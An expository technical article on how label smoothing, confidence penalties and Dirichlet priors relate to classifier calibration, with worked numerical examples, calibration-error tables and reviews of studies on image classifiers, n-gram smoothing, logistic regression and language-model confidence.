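# Dirichlet Priors on Class Probabilities, Label Smoothing and Confidence Penalties

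## Class probabilities, overconfidence and the Dirichlet distribution

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes, written K. A neural network classifier usually outputs class probabilities, K non-negative numbers that sum to one, and users read the largest as the network's confidence in its answer. Ordinary training pushes this number towards one, sometimes higher than the network's accuracy justifies. Researchers counter this with regularisers, which are additions to training that favour some solutions over others. Label smoothing moves some of the probability in each training label from the correct class to the others. The confidence penalty rewards predictions that spread their probability over several classes. A Dirichlet prior, which comes from Bayesian statistics, describes which vectors of class probabilities are plausible before any data are seen. The methods are closely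 related, but researchers disagree about how closely, and about whether a prior should lower confidence at all.

Understanding the disagreement requires a few definitions. A network that classifies photographs as cats, dogs or foxes can illustrate nearly all of them.

### From raw scores to a training loss

For each photograph the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose that for one photograph they are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns logits z into class probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

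pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the class probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities.

The training label for a photograph of a cat is the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0), with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction p fits a label q:

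H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

With a one-hot label, every term but one is zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, here −ln 0.665 = 0.408. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of this loss over the labelled examples.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which proposed label smoothing, gives the slope of the loss with respect to logit k as pₖ − qₖ. In the example the slopes are −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, so a training step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The slopes are all zero only when p equals q. That cannot happen with finite logits, because q assigns zero to dog and fox while softmax gives every class a positive probability. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the cat probability to 0.867 and cuts the loss to 0.143. Multiplying the original logits by five,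 to (10, 5, 0), gives a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. Larger multiples always lower the loss further, and it approaches its minimum of zero as the multiple goes to infinity.

The same thing happens across a whole data set if the network can classify every training example correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that driving the cross-entropy to zero then requires the predictor to grow in size without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained with an added convex penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing. With this penalty, each example's logit has a finite target, and training gathers the logits around it.

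Entropy measures how spread out a single prediction is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a prediction is zero when it puts all the probability on one class and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.099, and the prediction (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) has an entropy of 0.832.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability vector is from another:

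KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The cross-entropy between a label distribution q and a predicted distribution p is the sum of H(q) and KL(q‖p). Training cannot change H(q), the entropy of the labels, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from label to prediction. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Let u be the even vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For the original prediction, KL(p‖u) is 0.266 and KL(u‖p) is 0.309, so the two are close. For the extreme prediction with logits (10, 5, 0), they are 1.06 and 3.91. The confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u), which can never exceed ln 3, while label smoothing uses KL(u‖p), which grows without bound as any class probability approaches zero.

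### Calibration and its measurement

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of its predictions with confidence p is correct. If the animal classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.665 on each of a thousand photographs, about 665 of those answers should be right. The classifier is overconfident if only 500 are right and underconfident if 800 are. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it cannot be established from a single photograph.

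The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The formula works for any stated probability, including one that a language model writes in text. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and give a probability for each. An audit left 87 problems, of which the model solved nine. The first four columns below are their data, and the last two show the ECE calculation.

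| Confidence band | Problems | Mean confidence | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513, which is very large. Every band here is overconfident, but the ECE would be the same if every band were underconfident by the same amount. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy. The table also shows that the share of solved problems rises from about 5% in the lowest band to 37.5% in the band above 0.80, which the ECE does not measure. The top band contains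 only one problem, so it is weak evidence. A mathematician could still use the confidence values to decide which problems to spend computing time on, even though the values are too high in every band.

A worthless classifier can also have an excellent ECE, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. If half of all photographs show cats, a program that answers "cat, 50%" without looking at the photograph is right half the time and has an ECE of zero. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced the confidence of every prediction with one constant, the average accuracy on separate data. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy did too, but ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted number, gave an ECE of 2.59%, so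 anyone comparing only accuracy and ECE would have preferred the constant.

Log loss and the Brier score both reveal it. Log loss is cross-entropy computed on test labels. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment it was 0.65 for the untouched network, 0.57 after temperature scaling and 1.45 with the constant. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the class probabilities and the one-hot label. For the prediction (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), a photograph of a cat gives a log loss of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.18, and a photograph of a fox gives 2.41 and 1.33. The scores differ most on confident errors, because log loss has no upper limit and the Brier score cannot exceed 2. If the network had logits (10, 5, 0) and the animal was a fox, the log loss would be 10.0 and the Brier score 1.99. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score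 only by reporting the true probabilities.

A proper score splits into parts. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) writes the Brier score as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the predictions separate the classes), plus a term that depends only on how common each class is. Resin applied this split to image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and found that one published recalibration method cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 (all scores are multiplied by 100). However, the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.781 to 1.832, and accuracy dropped from 95% to 89%. Log loss splits in a similar way, but its calibration part is a KL divergence instead of the squared distance used in the Brier score (*Rethinking Early Stopping*, 2025).

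Proper scores cannot replace a calibration measure, though. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a model can reach a low loss through high accuracy while remaining poorly calibrated, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score and a calibration error together, and a claim that a regulariser "improves calibration" deserves little weight without both.

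### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's output without changing its weights. The practitioner divides all logits by a single number T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on labelled examples that were not used in training, and uses the same T for every later prediction. With T = 2, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0) and the class probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Cat is still first and fox still last. Dividing by a positive number never reorders the logits, so accuracy does not change. A very large T makes the prediction almost even, and a T below 1 sharpens it.

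Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that the entropy of a prediction rises with the temperature, and that the fitting problem is convex in 1/T and therefore easy to solve. At the fitted temperature, the average log loss on the held-out labels equals the average entropy of the corrected probabilities. They also showed that the method fails if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, because more confidence then always lowers the loss and the best T is zero. This is the infinite-logit problem with one parameter instead of millions. A perfect record may just mean that the held-out set was too small, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1 or adding slight regularisation to the fit.

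### How overconfident networks have been, and are

This became a research field after Guo and colleagues compared a small, old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset in 2017. The old network had an ECE of 4.85%. The deep one had an ECE of 16.53%, because its confidence was nearly always too high, and temperature scaling brought this down to 1.26%. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. In their experiments, ECE rose with depth and width and fell with weight decay, an older regulariser that keeps weights small. They did not claim to have shown causes, but they offered a mechanism that follows from the mathematics of cross-entropy. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27%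 while test log loss got worse.

Overconfidence must have causes besides memorised training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that certain classifiers are overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters. The review also reports the main result of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which is that a network's structure matters more for calibration than its size, and that newer designs, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

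The 2017 finding has since partly reversed for image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent designs on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class benchmark, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the three, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older and less accurate vision transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The pattern did not carry over to medical images, where networks with a higher error rate again tended to have a higher ECE. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they list heavy regularisation as a possible cause, which would mean that some of these networks were corrected more than they needed to be.

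A base language model, trained only to predict the next token of text, is a softmax classifier over its vocabulary. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models were well calibrated on question answering. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering.

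Most tests of finished chat models use the confidence that a model writes in its answer, which is not a softmax output and need not agree with one. Overconfidence is common by that measure. Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367 on the same four-option test, where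 blind guessing at a stated 25% would score 0.1875. (This version of the score looks only at the chosen answer, so its maximum is 1.) The direction of the error in current models depends on the model, its training and the difficulty of the questions, so a regulariser that can only lower confidence is a riskier default than it was in 2017, when neural networks could fairly be described as overconfident.

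### The Dirichlet distribution

So far the class probabilities for a photograph have been a single vector. A Bayesian treats the right vector as unknown and spreads belief over all the possible ones. With three classes the possible vectors fill a triangle. Its corners are certain cat, certain dog and certain fox, and its centre is the even vector. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over this triangle, or over its counterpart for any K. Its density, in the form that Ulmer (2021), in *A Survey on Evidential Deep Learning for Single-Pass Uncertainty Estimation*, gives it, is

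Dir(p; α) = (1 / B(α)) × Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

The αₖ are the concentration parameters, one positive number for each class, and B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. If α₀ is the sum of the αₖ, the mean for class k is αₖ / α₀. The mode, the point of highest density, is (αₖ − 1) / (α₀ − K) for class k, provided that every αₖ is above 1.

A symmetric Dirichlet uses the same α for every class. Its density is proportional to the product of the class probabilities raised to the power α − 1, an exponent that changes sign at α = 1. The table gives the density at the even vector and at two predictions of the animal classifier.

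| α | Even vector | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.31 | 291 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 1.76 | 0.00004 |

When α = 1, the density is flat. When α is above 1, the density peaks at the centre of the triangle and falls to zero at the edges, so near-certain predictions are very implausible under the prior. When α is below 1, the density is lowest at the centre and rises steeply towards the edges and corners, so confident predictions are more plausible.

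If a Dirichlet prior has parameters αₖ and class k is observed Nₖ times, the posterior is a Dirichlet with parameters αₖ + Nₖ, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by pₖ once for each observation of class k. The posterior stays in the same family as the prior, a property called conjugacy. For example, observing one cat updates the flat prior Dir(1, 1, 1) to Dir(2, 1, 1), whose density is 6 × p(cat). This density is zero along the edge where cat is impossible and rises linearly to its maximum at the cat corner.

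A classifier has to report one vector, and two natural choices from this posterior are its mean and its mode. The posterior mean averages over the triangle and gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the point where prior density times likelihood is highest, which is the corner (1, 0, 0). It therefore rules out every other animal after one observation, although the mean still gives them a combined probability of 1/2 for the next one. More data shrink the difference, but after a hundred cats and nothing else, the mean gives cat 101/103, or 0.981, and the MAP estimate is still exactly 1. Because a flat prior adds nothing to the likelihood, the MAP estimate is also the one-hot vector that training with cross-entropy approaches by making the logits ever larger.

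A stronger prior moves the MAP estimate off the corner. After one cat label, Dir(2, 2, 2) becomes Dir(3, 2, 2), whose mode is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This is also the posterior mean under the flat prior. The two match because a prior with parameter α adds α pseudo-counts, or imaginary observations, to each class when the classifier reports the posterior mean, but only α − 1 when it reports the mode.

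## The view that label smoothing is a Dirichlet prior

Label smoothing began as a practical device for one image classifier, without a derivation from Bayes' rule. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, derived the label-smoothing loss from MAP estimation with a symmetric Dirichlet prior on the class probabilities. The algebra is short and correct, but it is less clear how much it explains, because a prior normally loses influence as data accumulate, while label smoothing keeps the same influence however large the training set is.

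### The method and its origin

Christian Szegedy and his co-authors introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They had two objections to one-hot labels. A network that learns to put full probability on every training label may not generalise. Such a network also develops large gaps between its logits, and because the slope of the loss with respect to any logit always lies between −1 and 1, large gaps take many training steps to undo. Their remedy was to replace the one-hot label q with a mixture:

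q′ₖ = (1 − ε) qₖ + ε/K

With ε = 0.1, the animal classifier's label for a cat changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). This is the average label we would get if the trainer kept the true label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise drew one uniformly at random from all K classes, including the correct one. Label smoothing uses this average directly instead of sampling labels.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss splits into two parts, where u is the even vector:

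H(q′, p) = (1 − ε) H(q, p) + ε H(u, p)

The second part is ε times KL(u‖p), plus a constant. Szegedy and his co-authors allowed any fixed distribution in place of u and suggested the prior distribution over labels. With that choice, smoothing on a data set with far more cats than foxes would move more probability to cats than to foxes. In their experiments they used the uniform distribution.

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. These gains in accuracy are small, and the experiment did not measure calibration.

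### From prior to loss

Zhang and Sabuncu's derivation starts with a single training example. Its class probabilities p are unknown, the prior on them is a symmetric Dirichlet with parameter α, and its label is class y. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood p_y, so the logarithm of the posterior density is

ln p_y + (α − 1) Σₖ ln pₖ + constant

Now let α = 1 + b/K. The MAP estimate adds α − 1 pseudo-counts to each class, so b is the total over all K classes. Maximising the posterior density means minimising

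−ln p_y − (b/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

This is a cross-entropy whose label puts a weight of 1 + b/K on the correct class and b/K on each of the others. The weights add up to 1 + b. Dividing them by this total and setting ε = b/(1 + b) gives the smoothed label, which has probability 1 − ε + ε/K on the correct class and ε/K on each wrong one.

The division does not move the minimum of this loss, but it does change the solution if training includes a second penalty such as weight decay. At ε = 0.1 the MAP loss is 1.11 times the label-smoothing loss, so a practitioner who switched from label smoothing to the MAP loss would have to raise the weight decay by 11% to keep the same solution.

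For ten classes and ε = 0.1, b is ε/(1 − ε) = 0.111 and α is 1.011. This adds one ninth of an imaginary label to each real one, spread evenly over the ten classes. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the smoothed label, which is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one. The ratio of these two probabilities is 91, so the logit for the correct class exceeds each of the others by ln 91 = 4.51.

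| K | ε | b | α | Correct class | Each wrong class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 1.037 | 0.933 | 0.033 | ln 28 = 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 1.011 | 0.91 | 0.01 | ln 91 = 4.51 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 1.0001 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | ln 9,001 = 9.11 |

The gap is ln(1 + K/b), so the same ε permits a larger gap when there are more classes. The concentration parameters are all close to 1, the value at which the Dirichlet density is flat, so the prior is very weak. It still moves the estimate a long way from the corner of the simplex because the estimate is based on only one label.

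Values of ε are not always comparable across papers because some use ε for the total probability on the wrong classes only. Zhang and Sabuncu do this in their appendix, where the prior for ten classes and b = 0.111 has an ε of 0.09 instead of 0.1. Multiplying their ε by K/(K − 1) converts it to the original definition. The difference is negligible for a thousand classes, but for two classes their ε of 0.1 corresponds to an original ε of 0.2.

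### Smoothed counts

The idea of adding imaginary observations is much older than neural networks. Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, since even a long unbroken record of sunrises does not make the next one certain. If class k occurs Nₖ times in N observations, additive smoothing, also called add-λ smoothing, estimates its probability as

(Nₖ + λ) / (N + Kλ)

This is the observed frequency mixed with the even vector, whose share is ε = Kλ/(N + Kλ). With one observation and λ = b/K, the mixture is the smoothed label. If ε is 0.1 for one observation, it falls to about 0.001 for a hundred observations with the same λ.

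Language modellers relied on smoothed counts for decades. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it by counting what followed those words in the training text. Without smoothing, it assigns zero probability to any text containing an n-word sequence that does not appear in the training text. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) sets out to prove that label smoothing of an n-gram model is the same as add-λ smoothing. Its theorem states that a label-smoothing penalty of strength γ produces the add-λ estimate with λ = γ/V, where V is the vocabulary size, including an end-of-text symbol.

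Whether this theorem covers label smoothing as people use it depends on how often the penalty applies. In the objective that Malagutti and colleagues state in their main text, a history that occurs a hundred times incurs the penalty a hundred times. In their proof, each history incurs it once. The two versions have different solutions. Write N for the number of times the history occurs and Nₓ for the number of times word x follows it:

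Penalty once per history: (Nₓ + γ/V) / (N + γ)

Penalty once per occurrence: (Nₓ/N + γ/V) / (1 + γ)

Only the version in the proof is add-λ smoothing. The other mixes the observed frequencies with the even vector in a fixed proportion, ε = γ/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.111 the even vector has these shares:

| Occurrences of the history | Penalty once per history | Penalty once per occurrence |
|---|---|---|
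| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Label smoothing in neural language models applies to the label of every word in the training text, so these models follow the right-hand column. The theorem holds for the penalty used in its proof, but ordinary label smoothing matches add-λ smoothing only if λ grows in proportion to the count of the history. Such a λ removes the main benefit of add-λ smoothing, which is that it corrects frequent histories less than rare ones.

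### Smoothed labels in logistic regression

Statisticians arrived at the same modified labels by putting a prior on the coefficients of logistic regression. Logistic regression is a two-class classifier in which the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its coefficients become infinite when the inputs separate the two classes perfectly. In 1979 Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker described a family of priors for models of this type. For logistic regression, their prior has the same mathematical form as the likelihood of imaginary labels at the inputs in the data. Rigon and Aliverti (2023), in *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models*, used this prior to keep the coefficients finite.

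Let d be the number of coefficients and n the number of binary observations. (Statisticians usually write p for the number of coefficients, but p already stands for the class probabilities.) Rigon and Aliverti's default adds d imaginary observations in total, shares them equally among the n inputs, and makes half of them successes and half failures. Each label y, which is 0 or 1, then becomes

(n/(n + d)) y + (d/(n + d)) × ½

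This is label smoothing with K = 2 and ε = d/(n + d). With 4 coefficients and 76 observations, ε is 0.05 and a label of 1 becomes 0.975. With 7,996 observations, ε is 0.0005. The user can pass the modified labels to standard logistic regression software. Rigon and Aliverti proved that a unique finite solution always exists if no input variable is a linear combination of the others.

On data from an endometrial cancer study, ordinary maximum likelihood gave an infinite estimate for one coefficient, while the modified labels gave 3.43, with a standard error of 1.89. In a simulation based on a study of low birthweight, modifying the labels shrank the bias of the first coefficient from −1.42 to −0.08 and its root mean squared error from 6.88 to 5.71. A weak prior should bring these benefits when data are scarce.

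### Whether more data wash the prior out

The logistic-regression prior has the weight of d observations regardless of the size of the data set, so enough real data will outweigh it. Label smoothing adds b pseudo-counts for every training example, so the number of pseudo-counts grows in proportion to the data. At ε = 0.1, a million labelled photographs add 111,111 pseudo-counts.

Label smoothing changes the predictions even with unlimited data. A flexible enough network will converge to (1 − ε) times the true class probabilities plus ε/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, its output for a class with true probability 0.99 will approach 0.901, whereas with a prior of fixed total weight it would approach 0.99.

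Zhang and Sabuncu's framework contains a possible defence. It treats the unknown class probabilities as a separate vector for each input, with its own prior and only one label. A thousand photographs then have a thousand unknown vectors and a thousand priors, and a constant ε follows from Bayes' rule. However, this requires the vectors to be independent, and a classifier is useful only because similar inputs have similar class probabilities. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that near-duplicate images with different labels are informative about each other, so they train a network to approximate the MAP estimates for all inputs together, which they call amortised MAP estimation. The network can share information between examples, but the loss still includes a full prior for each one.

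Repeated labels show the difference most clearly. Suppose 100 people label the same photograph, and 90 answer cat, 10 answer dog and none answer fox. The photograph has one unknown vector of class probabilities, so the prior should count once. With b = 0.111, the MAP estimate is 0.899 for cat, 0.100 for dog and 0.0004 for fox. Label smoothing with the corresponding ε of 0.1 treats the answers as 100 training examples, and its loss is lowest at 0.843, 0.123 and 0.033. Label smoothing therefore gives fox about 90 times as much probability as the MAP estimate does.

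The contrast with logistic regression is less sharp for large models. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2024), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, studied models whose number of coefficients grows along with the data. If the ratio κ = d/n stays fixed, Rigon and Aliverti's default gives ε = κ/(1 + κ) however much data there is, which is 0.167 at κ = 0.2. The default worked well in simulations with a moderate κ and a weak signal, but as κ and the signal strength increased, the estimated coefficients shrank severely towards zero. Sterzinger and Kosmidis judged the uncorrected estimates practically useless for recovering the true coefficients over most of the range, and derived a rescaling that recovers them reliably.

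Many neural networks have more weights than training examples, and this theory does not cover that case. A constant ε is therefore not obviously wrong for a large network, since the logistic-regression prior can behave the same way. But the Dirichlet derivation gives no reason to choose 0.1, and the logistic-regression results suggest that smoothing that never fades may leave a bias that needs correcting after training.

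### The choice of coordinates

A MAP estimate is the peak of a density, which is probability per unit of volume. Changing the coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others, so the peak can move even though the beliefs are the same. *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (MacKay, 1998) shows that, for models parameterized by probabilities, using logits as the coordinates can improve on the traditional choice of the probabilities themselves.

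Moving from probabilities to logits multiplies a Dirichlet density by the product of all the class probabilities, which raises every exponent from αₖ − 1 to αₖ. The peak then lies at αₖ/α₀, which is the mean of the distribution in probability coordinates.

The choice of coordinates has a large effect on label smoothing. With ten classes, the prior Dir(1.011, …, 1.011) and one label, the posterior peaks at 0.91 for the correct class in probability coordinates, but at 0.18 in logit coordinates. To move the logit peak to 0.91, the prior must have α = b/K = 0.011. Such a prior has nearly all its probability mass close to the corners of the simplex, where one class is almost certain.

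The same training loss therefore corresponds to a nearly flat prior in one set of coordinates and to a prior that strongly favours confident predictions in the other. Using label smoothing does not show that a researcher expects uncertain predictions. Similarly, the effect of setting α below 1 on confidence depends on how the estimate is computed.

Rigon and Aliverti's prior is a practical example. In the simplest case, with a single success probability and m trials, it is a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which is a Dirichlet for two classes. Its density is highest near 0 and 1, yet it pulls the estimate towards one half. After y successes the estimate is (y + ½)/(m + 1), because it is the posterior mode of the coefficient, which is a logit. Rigon and Aliverti also answer the complaint that modes are arbitrary. For conjugate priors in models of this family, the posterior mode minimises the expected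 entropy loss, and estimates that minimise this loss do not depend on the coordinates.

Label smoothing can also be justified using the posterior mean instead of the posterior's peak. Under a prior with α = b/K, the posterior mean after one label is exactly the smoothed label. The mean for each class is the Bayesian probability that the next label for this input will be that class, and it is the same in any coordinates. This supports the label-smoothing target for a single example, but it does not explain why the prior should be counted again with every similar example.

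### From outputs to weights

The analogy is also incomplete because training chooses the network's weights, which then determine the class probabilities. The smoothing penalty can be written as a function of the weights by multiplying the Dirichlet densities of the predictions at all the training inputs. This product is a prior over the weights only if its integral over all possible weights is finite, so that it can be scaled to integrate to one.

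The total over all weight settings is finite in logistic regression, as Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved, but infinite in many neural networks. Rectified linear units, for example, pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights that enter such a unit, including its constant term, and halving all the weights that leave it therefore does not change the network's output. This rescaling can be repeated or reversed without limit, so an infinite volume of weight settings shares the same predictions and the same penalty, and no constant can scale the total to one.

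Adding weight decay solves this problem. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, which has a finite integral, and multiplying that prior by the smoothing term keeps the integral finite because the term has an upper limit. The combined prior still depends on the training inputs, so collecting more photographs changes it. It also constrains predictions for new inputs only indirectly, through the shared weights.

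A prior with an infinite integral can leave the posterior undefined in Bayesian methods that average over many settings of the weights. Practitioners can still minimise the loss, because that only requires the penalty to be computable.

### A separate prior for each input

A symmetric Dirichlet applies the same prior to a clear photograph of a cat and to a blurred one that could be a fox. Zhang and Sabuncu mainly wanted to replace it with a different prior for each input, and they used this idea to explain self-distillation. In self-distillation, a trained network (the teacher) supplies class probabilities as labels for a second network with the same architecture (the student). The student is often more accurate than its teacher, which is puzzling because both networks have the same capacity and train on the same data.

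In their account the teacher's logits t set the pseudo-counts:

αₖ = 1 + β exp(tₖ/T)

Here β sets the strength of the prior, and T is a temperature that flattens the teacher's predictions. Using this Dirichlet prior in the MAP loss gives the usual distillation loss with an extra weight on each example. As T grows, the pseudo-counts become equal and the loss becomes label smoothing.

Suppose the animal classifier is the teacher, and the student's label is 60% one-hot and 40% teacher prediction. For the photograph with teacher probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the label is (0.866, 0.098, 0.036). For a photograph where the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.993, the label gives it 0.997. Label smoothing with the same average strength would give both photographs the same label, with equal probabilities for dog and fox.

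A weak point in the derivation is the strength of each prior, which the teacher's training does not determine. Adding 10 to all the teacher's logits leaves its predictions unchanged but, at T = 1, multiplies the pseudo-counts by about 22,000. Zhang and Sabuncu note this ambiguity, and they also found that at useful temperatures the additional weights were too similar to make much difference. Their experiments omit the weights and therefore test ordinary distillation rather than the exact loss that the Dirichlet prior implies.

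Zhang and Sabuncu first repeated self-distillation for ten generations on CIFAR-100, using each student as the next teacher. Test accuracy generally rose, as did the average entropy of the teachers' predictions and what they call confidence diversity, which measures how widely the probability on the correct class varies across training images. They then trained students from a single teacher at different temperatures. Raising the temperature improved accuracy by much more than the ten generations had. Above T = 2.5, entropy kept rising but confidence diversity levelled off, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same point. This suggests that variation between inputs matters more than uncertainty in general, but the evidence is only correlational because temperature changes both.

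Zhang and Sabuncu ran a more controlled comparison, using two network designs on CIFAR-100, a set of bird photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet. They set the temperature so that the correct class had an average label of about 0.85, the same as under label smoothing. Self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing in every case, and its ECE was generally much lower. Both methods beat training on one-hot labels. They ran each experiment five times but did not tune the settings of any method, so the comparison may not show the best each can do.

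Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed Beta smoothing, which needs less computation and no teacher. At each training step, it ranks the images in the current batch by the confidence of a running-average version of the network. It then draws one random number per image from a Beta distribution and assigns the numbers in rank order, so the image with the highest confidence gets the largest number. Each number becomes the correct-class probability in a soft label, which the method mixes with the one-hot label. Images with lower confidence therefore receive more smoothing. Because this prior changes at every step, Zhang and Sabuncu do not regard the procedure as strict MAP estimation.

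Beta smoothing was more accurate than label smoothing in all but one comparison, and much better calibrated. Most of the advantage disappeared when Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the random numbers to images without ranking them. The variation between labels therefore has to reflect which images are harder. Students of a better teacher also did better when the average amount of smoothing was the same.

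In a test on CIFAR-10, the student's relative advantage over its teacher shrank as the training set grew, as one would expect of a regulariser. The penalty still applied once per example, so the benefit shrank even though the prior did not fade.

Malagutti and colleagues found some support in language tasks for a prior that depends on the input. They converted several n-gram smoothing techniques into penalties for small neural language models. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which mixes the word frequencies after the current history with those after a shorter history, did best. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better) was 147.1 without a penalty, 142.1 with the add-λ penalty and 137.4 with the Jelinek–Mercer penalty. On German-to-English translation, the corresponding BLEU scores, which measure overlap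 with human translations, were 32.9, 33.2 and 33.7.

These results support the practical value of such penalties more strongly than they support the theory. The published formula adds a term for the texts that smoothing makes less likely, but the decomposition behind it requires subtracting that term. If the experiments used the published formula, they tested methods related to the classical techniques, not exact equivalents. Both data sets were also small.

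### Several labels for one input

The Dirichlet prior is best justified when several people label the same input, because its pseudo-counts are then added to real counts. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people, who decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They often disagreed, so the share of people choosing each answer directly estimates the class probabilities.

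Kohli first checked whether label smoothing could replace the annotators. Language models trained on majority labels had an average KL divergence of 0.226 from the human answers on new sentence pairs. The best of five label-smoothing strengths reduced it to 0.175, and training on all 100 labels per pair reduced it to 0.136. Label smoothing did not make the models better at identifying ambiguous pairs. The correlation between the entropy of their predictions and that of the human answers was 0.487 with majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with label smoothing, and 0.643 with the full set of labels.

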